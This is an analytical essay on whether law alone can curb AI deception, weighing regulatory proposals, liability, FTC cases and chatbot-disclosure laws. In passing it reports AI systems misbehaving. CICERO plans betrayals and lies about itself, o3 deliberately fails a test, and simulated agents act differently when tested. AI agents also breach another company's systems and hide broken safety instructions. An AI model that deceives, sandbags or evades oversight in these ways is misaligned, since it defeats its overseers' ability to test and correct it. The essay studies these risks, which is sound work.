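# Whether regulation alone can address AI deception, or technical measures are needed as well

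## What AI deception is, and the two ways of dealing with it

AI deception occurs when an AI system systematically induces false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition comes from *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of AI systems that had learned to mislead people or other systems. In public debate, the term also covers companies that make false claims about their AI and people who use AI to fool others. The two broad ways of dealing with these problems are regulation and technical measures. Legislators and regulators can place duties on the people and companies that build, sell or use AI. Researchers and engineers can test the systems, read their internal activity, mark their output or change how they learn. Whether regulation alone is enough depends a good deal on the kind of deception.

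### Deception, error and hallucination

In this definition, "systematic" means that the false beliefs follow from a regular pattern of behaviour, so a single slip does not count. "Outcome" means that the pattern arises because the system's training or task favoured something other than accuracy, such as winning a game or pleasing the user. A chatbot fits the definition if it agrees with whatever its user already thinks because training rewarded agreement, a habit researchers call sycophancy. Getting a date wrong because its training data were thin is an error and does not fit the definition.

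A language model's confident, plausible falsehoods are usually called hallucinations, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats them as a special case of error. In one of its examples, three popular models were asked for the title of computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, also distinguishes mistakes and hallucinations from deception in its brief of 19 March 2026, *AI Deception*. The Board says a system deceives when it misleads others about what it knows, intends or can do.

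The line is less clean than it looks. Training can reward a fluent guess over an admission of ignorance, and then an invented dissertation title also serves something other than the truth. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a survey with the same title, *AI Deception*, offer a way to sort such cases, using invented references as their example. A model that makes up a reference because it has no access to the real ones has erred. If the reference happens to impress the user, the error was a lucky one, and still an error. It becomes deception when three things hold:

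- the model produces the falsehood more often the more it gains from it;
- the falsehood recurs in similar situations;
- it measurably changes what the recipient believes and does, which experimenters can check by varying the conditions.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception more broadly, on a single scale with hallucination at the low end and deliberate-looking strategy at the high end. Figures for how often models "deceive" may therefore include plain errors. The narrower definition, which excludes hallucination, is more useful for discussing law and technical measures because the two problems have different remedies. Chen and colleagues recommend better data and calibration (matching a model's stated confidence to its accuracy) for hallucination, and adversarial tests and governance for deception.

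*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out that true statements and strategic omissions can also deceive. Checking facts can therefore miss some deception. Shi and colleagues found that all 50 published benchmarks they reviewed tested for fabricated content, but only nine tested for omissions and three touched on statements that are true but misleading.

### Whether a system has to intend it

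In ordinary speech, deceiving someone means misleading them on purpose. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) keeps this sense and adapts a definition from psychology to language models. Under that definition, deception is a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the communicator considers false. But nobody has settled whether a language model considers anything false or attempts anything deliberately.

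Park and colleagues avoid this problem by defining deception through behaviour. They think there are good arguments that some AI systems have beliefs and goals. Many philosophers hold that a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief in producing behaviour, whether in a brain or a neural network. But the definition does not depend on these arguments. If a language model only plays roles, as some critics hold, it can still take on a deceptive role, perhaps one that nobody expected. If it merely predicts the next word, we can still observe whether its predictions leave readers with true or false beliefs, and predictions that mislead readers can do harm whether or not the model has beliefs or goals.

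Chen and colleagues turn the same idea into a formal test with a sender and a receiver. The sender emits a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is reasonable given the receiver's belief, and that belief differs from the sender's own. The test does not require intent, but its last condition assumes that the model has something like a belief. An investigator who wants to apply the test strictly therefore still needs some way to find out what that belief was when the model emitted the signal.

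Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that deceptive-looking output does not prove that a deceptive mechanism produced it. Suppose a program uses one coin toss to determine whether it prints that it will trade on inside information, and another to determine whether it prints that it will tell the user. One time in four, it prints that it will trade and keep quiet. This reads like a plan to deceive, but the coin tosses have nothing to do with whether silence would mislead the user. An experimenter could look for stronger evidence of deception by comparing two falsehoods. Denying a trade that took place protects the gains, while confessing to a trade that never happened protects nothing. If a model favours the false denial and not the false confession, the advantage of misleading someone is probably part of the explanation.

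The coin-tossing program is a better objection to careless experiments than to Park and colleagues' definition, since a random result is hardly systematic. Shkolnikov accepts that their definition is useful for classifying risks but finds it too coarse to explain causes. That seems right, and it reflects a difference between what regulators and engineers need. Shi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model may have had no good information and completed the sentence plausibly. It may have had mixed evidence and gone along with the user's evident hopes. Or it may have had an objective that the false belief served, such as keeping the user engaged. A consumer law could treat the three cases alike because the user is equally misinformed in each, but an engineer has to distinguish them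 because better data would help with the first and do little about the last.

### Who deceives whom

A company may mislead buyers about what its AI product can do, how accurate it is, or how safe it is. Meta's claims about CICERO, a system that plays the alliance-building board game *Diplomacy*, are a similar case. Its developers described it as "largely honest and helpful" and said it would never intentionally backstab its allies, but Park and colleagues read the game records and found that it had planned betrayals in advance. Meta was addressing readers rather than customers, and it may not have been lying, but a false sales claim misleads people in the same way. A company can make a false sales claim even if its AI deceives no one or does nothing at all.

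A person may also use AI output to mislead others. In one example that Park and colleagues collected, scammers phoned people with synthetic voices that sounded like their relatives. Here the caller intends to deceive, as Shkolnikov stresses, and the AI system is a tool that may have followed its instructions exactly. The practical difficulty is to find the caller, or to give the person who answers a way to tell that the voice is artificial.

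An AI product can also mislead the person dealing with it. After CICERO's infrastructure went down for ten minutes during a game, a human player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. That answer could mislead the player about who or what they were playing against, even if no one at Meta wanted it. A sycophantic chatbot also belongs in this category, as does one that passes for a human customer-service agent, although in that case the company may well have designed the pretence.

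Last, a model may mislead its own developer or testers. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry exam with a hidden note that high scores would have unwelcome consequences for the model. The model worked out the correct answers but submitted a failing exam. Researchers call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging. The broader worry is scheming, which *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A scheming system pursues goals that differ from what its developers or deployers intended and conceals what it is doing from human oversight.

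The definition of Park and colleagues fits the last two situations, where the system itself misleads someone. The false advertisement and the cloned voice are cases of people deceiving others about AI or with it. Courts have long dealt with companies that lie to buyers and callers who lie to pensioners, but they cannot fine a model, so a law against deceptive models has to place its duties on a developer or deployer. A developer with those duties may itself be the one the model misleads.

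### The tools

Most of the legal tools are familiar from other industries. A ban forbids a practice or a product. A disclosure duty requires a company to tell people something, such as that they are talking to a machine. A reporting duty requires the company to tell a public authority about certain events or test results. Liability makes a party pay for harm it caused. In an audit, an outsider checks a company's statements against its records or systems. Audits are partly legal and partly technical, since the law may require them but the auditor often has to use technical methods.

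The technical tools work on the system or its output. Behavioural tests examine a model from outside. Testers may ask the same question in several ways and look for contradictions, or create a situation in which the model could gain by deceiving and see what it does. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether it is being deceptive. Watermarks are hidden statistical patterns in AI output that someone with the right key can detect. They can help show where a text or picture came from, but not whether it is true. Honesty training aims to make a model report truthfully what it believes and what it has done.

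### Two questions in one

"Is regulation enough?" sounds like a single question, and people who disagree about it are often answering different ones.

One drafting question is whether a law must name a technique. A legislature that wants people to be able to recognise synthetic images can prescribe a watermark, or it can require that the images be recognisable and let companies choose the method. Naming the method gives inspectors something definite to look for, but the law may still require that technique after engineers have learned to defeat it. Leaving the method open avoids that risk but invites argument about how recognisable the images must be.

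The other question is whether the law can work if no adequate technique exists, and better drafting cannot settle that. Take a liability rule under which a company pays for any harm its chatbot causes by deceiving a customer. The rule doesn't specify a technique, but a customer who sues has to show what the chatbot did, and perhaps that it was more than an honest error. The company can reduce what it owes only by finding the deceptive behaviour and training it out, or by withdrawing the product. If neither side has a method for detecting deception, the rule can still make the company pay after harm has come to light, but it does much less to prevent the harm and nothing about deception that no one discovers.

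Companies can meet some legal duties without any new science. A company that runs a chatbot knows that it is a chatbot and can say so on the screen. But Park and colleagues, whose proposal combines legal rules with technical research, would also require systems capable of deception to flag potentially deceptive outputs to the user. Nobody could comply with that requirement without a way to detect deception, even if the statute didn't mention one.

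How good a technique has to be also depends on its legal use. Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one honest answer in a hundred. An investigator could accept that rate when choosing which of a few hundred suspicious conversations to read first. But if a chatbot used the detector to add warnings to its answers, and gave a million honest answers a day, 10,000 of them would carry false warnings.

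Technical measures also depend on regulation, because a technique does nothing if companies don't use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers also face stronger incentives and accountability. In those cases, either developers had no duty to use the methods or nobody enforced it. But the statement also lists, among the research still to be done, evaluations that keep working when a model can tell that it is being tested. A legislature could order a developer to run such an evaluation, but the developer could not comply until someone had invented a reliable one.

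## The proposal to combine legal duties with technical research

Park and colleagues ended their 2024 survey in the journal *Patterns* by proposing measures for both legislators and researchers. Governments would treat AI systems capable of deception as high-risk products and pass laws that help people recognise AI systems and their output. Researchers would look for better ways to detect and reduce deception, partly with government funding. The legal and technical work is meant to proceed together, but several of the legal duties only make sense once the research has succeeded.

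### The four proposals

The high-risk status comes from a draft of the EU's AI Act, which sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. It banned systems at the top level and attached special duties to those one level below. Park and colleagues would place any system capable of deception at one of these two levels by default. (The final Act bans certain deceptive techniques, which is a much narrower rule.) They would include systems that only play games, such as CICERO, because developers can apply what they learn from them to other products. They suggest that an ethics board might have persuaded Meta to use a collaborative game instead of *Diplomacy*.

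The proposed "bot-or-not" laws would require chatbots to introduce themselves as AIs, and AI-generated images and videos to carry a sign such as a thick red border. One case behind the proposal was a mental-health provider that offered counselling with the help of GPT-3, an early language model, without making this clear to users. Because people can remove a border to pass off an AI image as real, the proposal also includes watermarks, searchable databases of each company's AI outputs, and digital signatures for work made by people. Companies would have to stay ahead of attackers who try to defeat these measures, and may fail even with their best efforts.

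Detection research would study both a model's behaviour and its internal activity. Checking a model's answers for contradictions can miss a model that lies consistently, and Park and colleagues warn that training a model to pass such checks could make it a better liar. They also describe a murder game in which AI players made remarks like "It's so sad to see that Billy has died" about their own victims. The remark isn't false, and experimenters could call it deceptive only because killers who made such remarks were less likely to be caught.

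Developers can start making systems less deceptive by choosing different training tasks, since competitive games like poker reward bluffing. Making language models less deceptive is harder. Park and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which means that a model's statements are true, from honesty, which means that they match the model's internal picture of the world. Giving a model a more accurate picture of the world can make it more truthful, but it also gives the model a better idea of what people believe and want, which is useful for deceiving them. Park and colleagues therefore want separate research on honesty.

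### Which duties need a working detector

Park and colleagues propose seven duties for AI systems classed as high-risk, along with a rule about release. The table shows which of these requirements a company could meet only if it had some way to detect deception.

| Duty | What the company would have to do | Does it need a detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identify risks, tell users about them and test regularly for deceptive behaviour | For the tests |
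| Documentation | Give regulators technical documents before release | No |
| Record-keeping | Log outputs, monitor them for deception and report incidents | For the monitoring |
| Transparency | Flag potentially deceptive outputs to the user | Yes |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can supervise it effectively | Partly, since the system may mislead its supervisors |
| Robustness | Run backup systems that correct deceptive behaviour, and keep the system away from critical infrastructure | For the backup systems |
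| Information security | Protect the model from theft | No |
| Release rule | Hold the system back until reliable safety tests prove it trustworthy | Yes |

A regulator may need a deception detector even to decide which systems are high-risk. If "capable of deception" means that a system has learned to deceive, the regulator first has to find out which systems have. The regulator can apply the term without a test if it means only that a system could mislead someone, but then it covers every general language model.

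A rough detector may be good enough for monitoring, but flagging outputs to users requires one with very few false alarms. The release rule is the hardest to satisfy because the developer has to show that deception is absent. Suppose a model deceives in one conversation in 10,000. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations with it and use a perfect detector still have about a 90% chance of finding no deception. If the model then has a million conversations a day after release, about 100 of them will be deceptive.

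That calculation assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Park and colleagues describe a simulation of evolution in which experimenters removed any AI agents that reproduced too quickly in a test environment. The surviving agents had learned to reproduce slowly during the test and quickly the rest of the time, much as Volkswagen programmed its engines to lower their emissions during inspections. Running the same test more often would not have exposed these agents.

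A regulator who applied the release rule literally might therefore have to keep every general language model off the market, while one who accepted the best available tests would approve models on weak evidence. Park and colleagues wrote in 2023 that detection methods were still preliminary and that nobody knew how to reliably keep AI systems from developing unintended goals. Peter Park, the survey's first author, has also doubted that regulators can strictly enforce such rules while developers lack the techniques to comply. This weakness is serious but affects only part of the package, because a regulator could enforce the duties on documentation, logging and information security without any advance in detection.

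### Standards for truthful statements

An earlier proposal avoids the question of what a model believes. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggested that AI systems should have to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Laws against lying often require proof that the speaker intended to deceive or that the falsehood did harm, but under this standard an investigator would need to show neither. *Truthful AI* also argued for this standard over a test of honesty, because a system rewarded in training for saying something false might come to believe it, and would then pass the honesty test.

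The proposal includes two kinds of institution to apply the standard. Certifiers would examine a system before release. They would need full access to it, a way to assess how truthful it is, and some guarantee that the company then releases the same version. Adjudicators would rule on statements that people challenge after release, and would need records of what the system said and in what context. Other organisations could try to provoke falsehoods from systems already in use and publish the results, as consumer groups do when they test other products.

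This means looking for falsehood instead of deception, which is easier when the facts are easy to check. Evans and colleagues contrast a carmaker whose AI quotes fuel consumption with a public health agency whose AI told people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne. Somebody would have to rule on the second claim while experts still disagreed, and whoever controlled the rulings could use them for censorship or propaganda. Evans and colleagues take this danger seriously and would target only egregious falsehoods.

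The standard also misses deception that uses only true statements. It depends on what current systems can recognise as false, so a model that hides its abilities from testers could lead the authorities to set the standard too low. Evans and colleagues accept that nobody can enforce a standard without detecting violations, unless companies can credibly show that they comply. Their proposal reduces the detection problem but still needs technical work.

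### Advancing on all fronts

By 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board had argued in a brief that regulation, monitoring and safer design must advance together. It considered no current detection method sufficient on its own, whether the method analyses text, tests a model from outside or inspects the model's internal activity. The Board was also cautious about safer design, because systems may adapt to it. It called for shared evaluation standards and for action before more deceptive systems become part of widely used products.

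Limits on a system's autonomy and access, one of the Board's design measures, deserve more attention than they usually get. A company that requires approval for its AI agent's payments reduces what the agent could gain by lying, even if the company doesn't know whether the agent lies. Such limits are a technical measure against deception that doesn't depend on detecting it, and an inspector can check them fairly easily, so a law that requires them may be enforceable today. But they make the agent less useful, and it can still mislead the person who approves the payments.

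Chen and colleagues propose combining legal and technical work in audits. Auditors would use both data analysis and methods for interpreting a model's internal workings, and community and governance bodies would also take part. Chen and colleagues also call for verifiable reporting and controls built into the hardware. Combining the audits addresses a weakness that either kind would have alone. For example, an inspector who reads only the company's paperwork learns what the company believes about its model, and the company may be wrong. But Chen and colleagues list two obstacles that could defeat the combined audit too: models may learn to deceive the auditing tools, and their behaviour after release may change faster than regulators can respond.

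### Liability alone

A supporter of liability would say that this proposal is unnecessary. The company that trains a chatbot knows far more about it than any regulator. If the company has to pay for the harm its chatbot's deceptions cause, it has a reason to find the cheapest remedy, whether that is a detector, a change in training or a human who checks the answers. It can switch methods as the science improves, without waiting for a new statute. Courts can also decide claims one at a time, based on facts that are already known.

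The argument works well when victims know what happened to them. Suppose a sales chatbot's false claims cost customers £10 million a year, and the company could fix the problem for £1 million. If every customer sued and won, the company would pay for the fix. If customers recovered only 5% of their losses because most never found out, the company would expect to pay £500,000, which is less than the fix would cost. Courts could multiply the damages by 20 to make up for the claims nobody brought, but someone would have to estimate how much deception had gone undiscovered.

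Evans and colleagues anticipated much of this. They point out that a deception can harm people without their realising it took place, and that tracing harm back to a statement is difficult and expensive. A company can often plausibly claim that its system's falsehoods were accidental, and if the system is doing well commercially, the company has little incentive to correct them. Liability could even discourage a company from testing for deception, since the results might later prove that it knew. Liability therefore depends on other ways of detecting deception, and these may have to be technical.

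### Research first

Others would put research ahead of new duties, because they expect companies to comply only on paper with a duty nobody can verify. A company told to monitor for deception would choose a test that its model passes, file the result and change nothing. The public would then trust the model more than it deserves. Training models to pass a weak test could also teach them to hide their deception better. Evans and colleagues offer some support for doing the research first when they write that truthfulness standards will gain wide acceptance only if truthful systems are available and practical.

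This objection is strong against the release rule and the duty to flag deceptive outputs, but weak against record-keeping. Without logs and incident reports, researchers have to study deception mostly in artificial experiments. Better methods also do not spread automatically. The Singapore Consensus found that developers left existing methods unused in many recent incidents. Evans and colleagues add that social standards can give developers an incentive to work on truthfulness. To address the timing problem, they propose starting with modest requirements and raising them as the technology improves. This seems more sensible than waiting for the research to be finished, since nobody has said what would count as finished.

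### Resilience first

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad range of defences against AI risks. Alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims their developers intend, is only one of them. They say societal resilience is the most neglected and must become central, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

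This argument is strong when applied to deception. A fraudster can run a freely available model from a country that will not prosecute him, and legal duties on law-abiding developers will not stop him. But a bank can phone its customer on a known number before it makes a large transfer, and a newspaper can check a video with a second witness. Neither has to know whether a lie came from a person or a machine, or whether the machine aimed to deceive, and the same checks also catch honest errors.

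Resilience measures help much less when the person who would do the checking has no reason to be suspicious. Someone whose chatbot flatters him every day may never seek a second opinion. A developer whose model misleads it in safety tests may release the model to millions of people before anyone outside can react. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, published that September by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, drew the immediate lesson that cybersecurity basics had been neglected, as an advocate of resilience would expect. But the panel was more worried that current training can lead agents to break safety instructions knowingly and conceal what they did. It left open whether today's safeguards will still work once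 agents can understand and plan around them.

Kapoor and colleagues don't reject the other defences, so their disagreement with Park and colleagues is mainly about priorities. Resilience may also need legal backing, because a bank that must refund defrauded customers has more reason to make the phone call.

### What each position predicts

If liability is enough, companies facing claims should find and fix deceptive behaviour without being told how, and authorities should be able to win cases without specialised technical evidence. Cases in which victims never learned of the deception would be strong evidence against this view.

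If supporters of doing research first are right, detailed legal duties would produce reports and labels but change little in what models do, at least until someone invents a reliable method. Developers would then adopt that method largely voluntarily. If companies ignored an effective technique until a law required it, that would be evidence for regulation.

Advocates of resilience would predict that rules for developers make little difference to determined fraudsters, and that the damage depends mostly on how well the targets can check what they see and hear. They would find it hardest to explain evidence that a model can deceive expert testers who have full access to it.

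The combined programme of Park and colleagues implies that the results of regulation will be more uneven. Duties to disclose, document and keep records should work straight away, but duties to find deception or prove its absence should work only as well as the available detectors, however severe the penalties.

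## Consumer protection law: false claims about AI and chatbots that pose as people

Consumer protection offers the best case for relying on law alone. When a company exaggerates what its AI product can do, the authorities know whom to sue and do not have to interpret a neural network's internal states. A chatbot that passes for a person is nearly as easy to deal with, because the company that runs it knows it is a machine.

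### A test that ignores intent

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, set out its test for deception in 1983. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way, meaning one likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to show that the claim deceived any customer, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in a comment to the agency.

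Fraud is harder to prove. The details vary between states, but a victim usually has to show that the defendant made a false statement, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and meant the victim to rely on it. The victim must also have relied on it and lost something as a result. If a company sincerely but wrongly claims that its symptom-checking app is as accurate as a doctor, it hasn't committed fraud, but it may well have violated Section 5, because the FTC judges the claim by its likely effect on buyers.

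Not requiring intent is especially useful when the product is an AI system. Law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that many legal rules depend on what the person who caused the harm intended. Today's AI systems do not have intentions in the way people do. Applied literally, such rules could let a company escape liability by having software do what would be illegal for an employee.

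*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes several recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests or other work. The main US hacking statute requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta write that when an agent acts by itself, nobody can identify a clearly responsible party.

Ayres and Balkin would treat an AI program as an agent and hold the people and organisations behind it to objective standards. The law could presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions. It could require reasonable care or impose strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was.

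These standards depend to different degrees on technical knowledge. A court has to ask what the company could have done to prevent the deception if it applies a standard of reasonable care, but not if it applies strict liability. If no known method would have worked, the company can argue that it was as careful as anyone could be, though the court might answer that it should have kept the product off the market. A better method of detecting deception would therefore make the duty of care more demanding without any change in the law.

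### The detector that was 98% accurate

In April 2025, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC, Workado advertised the tool as "98 percent" accurate, but independent testing found it was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

Workado claimed to have developed its AI content detection tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The complaint alleged that it had used only academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025). Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy.

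Chris Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". Whether that is right depends on what the 53% measures. The FTC's press release applied the figure to general-purpose content, which suggests a mixture of human and AI writing. But the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) gives it as the accuracy on non-academic AI-generated text. A tool that caught only 53% of AI texts but recognised 98% of human ones would be right about 75% of the time on an even mixture of the two.

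The tool was far less accurate than advertised on either reading, so the ambiguity didn't affect the case. But it would matter a great deal to a teacher, because a tool that guesses at random flags about half of all honest students' work as AI-written, while one that mostly errs by missing AI text may hardly ever flag honest work.

The FTC voted 3–0 in August 2025 to approve the final order against Workado. The company may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, tell eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The published terms include no fine for the original claim, but each violation of such an order can bring a fine of up to $53,088.

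This case depended on technical testing, because someone had to run the detector on texts of known origin and count the errors. The FTC didn't need new science, and it didn't have to inspect how the detector worked or explain why it made mistakes. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), noted that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims were still developing and would probably call for information about a model's training and testing.

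Workado's product was itself a technical measure against deception. Anyone who believed the 98% figure would have trusted the tool's results too much. Customers had no easy way to check the figure themselves, so somebody else needs to test the detection tools on the market.

The FTC brought a similar case against DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". A large part of the agency's 2024 complaint was the allegation that DoNotPay had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

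The same rule could require a company that advertises its model as honest to produce competent evidence that the model doesn't deceive people. If nobody knows how to obtain such evidence, the company would have to withdraw the claim. The FTC can enforce this today, even without a reliable lie detector for AI. But withdrawing the advertisement wouldn't change how often the model deceives people.

### Duties to say that a chatbot is a machine

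California's SB 1001, an early law on chatbots that pose as people, took effect in July 2019. It makes it illegal to use a bot online to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

A prosecutor must therefore prove that the defendant meant to hide that the bot was a bot, and did so to deceive. A business that never thought to disclose the bot may have broken no rule. The statute has no penalty of its own and gives deceived users no express right to sue, so enforcement mainly depends on the state's attorney general using California's general law on unfair competition. The statute has led to little visible enforcement.

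California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies regardless of intent. It covers companion chatbots, which respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs. If a reasonable person would otherwise believe they were talking to a human, the operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is artificial. The operator must also give users it knows to be minors a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. People injured by a violation can sue and recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not cover bots used only for customer service.

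In the EU, Article 50(1) of the AI Act is broader because it covers AI systems of any kind that interact directly with people. Providers must design these systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". There is an exception for some systems used to investigate crime. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rule, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duty has applied only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge its enforcement. (A separate duty, to mark AI output in a form that machines can read, needs much more engineering.)

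Both newer laws use the kind of objective tests that Ayres and Balkin recommend, and a company can comply with all three laws without a deception detector.

The rules still leave some awkward cases, such as a chatbot that tells a lonely user it is a real person while a line at the top of the screen identifies it as artificial. An operator can test for this by asking the chatbot whether it is human in a few hundred different ways and reading the answers. The test won't catch every lapse, but it is much easier than finding out whether a model is hiding its goals.

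The notice also corrects only the false belief that the chatbot is a person. The Illinois Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that some characters on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters, presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. A user who knows that such a character is software may still believe that its advice meets professional standards.

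### What disclosure achieves

Legislators often hope that people who know they are dealing with an AI will be more careful. Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested part of that idea in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, using a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that an expert AI model wrote the message, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about who wrote it.

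The messages moved participants' views of the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to that change, to how accurate people thought the message was, or to whether they intended to share it. This result held across party, age, education and previous experience with AI.

Nearly everyone believed what the label said about who had written the message, including those given a false label. That is encouraging for a disclosure law meant to stop people from mistaking a machine for a person, but labeling the author seems a poor way to protect people from a persuasive falsehood. The experiment has limits, because the label described the AI as an "expert" and the participants did not hold a conversation with it. They read a message, and a reader can weigh a written argument without caring much who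 wrote it.

Disclosure can greatly change how people respond to a chatbot in conversation. Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls made by humans and chatbots to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. The chatbot sold as well as proficient human workers when it didn't disclose its identity, but purchases fell by about 80% when it did so at the start of the call. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curter, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

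The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. The sales experiment is a strong argument for making disclosure compulsory. A company that could lose four-fifths of its sales by disclosing its chatbot is unlikely to do so voluntarily, and its honest competitors will lose business until everyone has to follow the same rule. No technical advance would remove the incentive to hide it. Disclosure may also have a drawback, because some of the customers who hung up may have turned down a product they would have liked.

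### State lawsuits

The most visible enforcement in the United States has come from state attorneys general, mostly under old laws. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke found that states were applying their existing rules on deceptive practices, licensing and advertising to AI products, according to *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (PYMNTS, July 2026). AI services marketed as replacements for doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals were a clear priority, and the firm considered Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI a landmark.

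Larger cases followed. In October, eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026), in violation of consumer protection laws (WDBO, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). California's attorney general sued separately in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). These are allegations, and a court may find otherwise.

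*The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes earlier suits by Utah, Texas and Arkansas against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over its chatbot, My AI. Snap had described the chatbot as safe and age-appropriate, but the complaints alleged that it gave advice on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent. A state can build such a case from ordinary evidence, by comparing the company's statements with the chatbot's, without having to decide whether the chatbot was deceiving anyone.

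Legal pressure can also determine whether a safeguard lasts. Character.AI voluntarily restricted minors' access to some of its chatbot features before it went bankrupt. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general warned in the bankruptcy proceedings that these restrictions were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them. Even an effective safeguard may disappear when a company is sold, unless the new owner is obliged to keep it.

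### The FTC's proposal of July 2026

At the federal level, the FTC has proposed a wider theory of deception with a different political aim. An executive order had directed it to explain when its powers override state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". In July 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to publish a policy statement, which is still a proposal, and invited comments until the end of that month.

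The FTC bases its argument on what AI companies promise, explicitly or by implication. Consumers expect a system to pursue their objectives as accurately as it can, so a company that secretly steers it towards another objective, such as an ideological one, may be deceiving them. Arnold & Porter explain that a company could avoid liability by disclosing the objective, but that a sentence buried in the terms of service might not be enough. Hallucinations caused by technical limits would not count as deception, although false claims about how often they happen could.

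Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, notes that this theory still concerns statements *about* a model. A model's false answer is deceptive under Section 5 only if the company led people to expect something else. He also thinks the reasoning would extend well beyond politics. For instance, if users reasonably expect product recommendations to serve their interests, a chatbot that secretly favours advertisers could violate the same rule. Such behaviour comes close to Park and colleagues' definition of AI deception.

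The proposal would also make cases harder to prove, because investigators would have to establish why a model gave a slanted answer, a question consumer law can usually leave to engineers. An investigator in the Workado case only had to count wrong answers. Under the proposal, an investigator would also have to work out whether a slanted answer came from deliberate steering, poor training data or an ordinary hallucination. Internal emails and training instructions might settle that, but if they don't, someone will have to experiment on the model.

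The conflict with state law mainly concerns Colorado. The state's original AI Act gave companies broad duties to avoid discriminatory outcomes, and legislators have since revised it. The FTC fears that a developer might alter a model's answers to reduce its liability under such a law, so that the answers no longer serve the aims users expect. If the developer didn't adequately disclose the change, complying with Colorado law would be no defence against a charge of deception. The FTC adds that federal law impliedly overrides state law where the two conflict.

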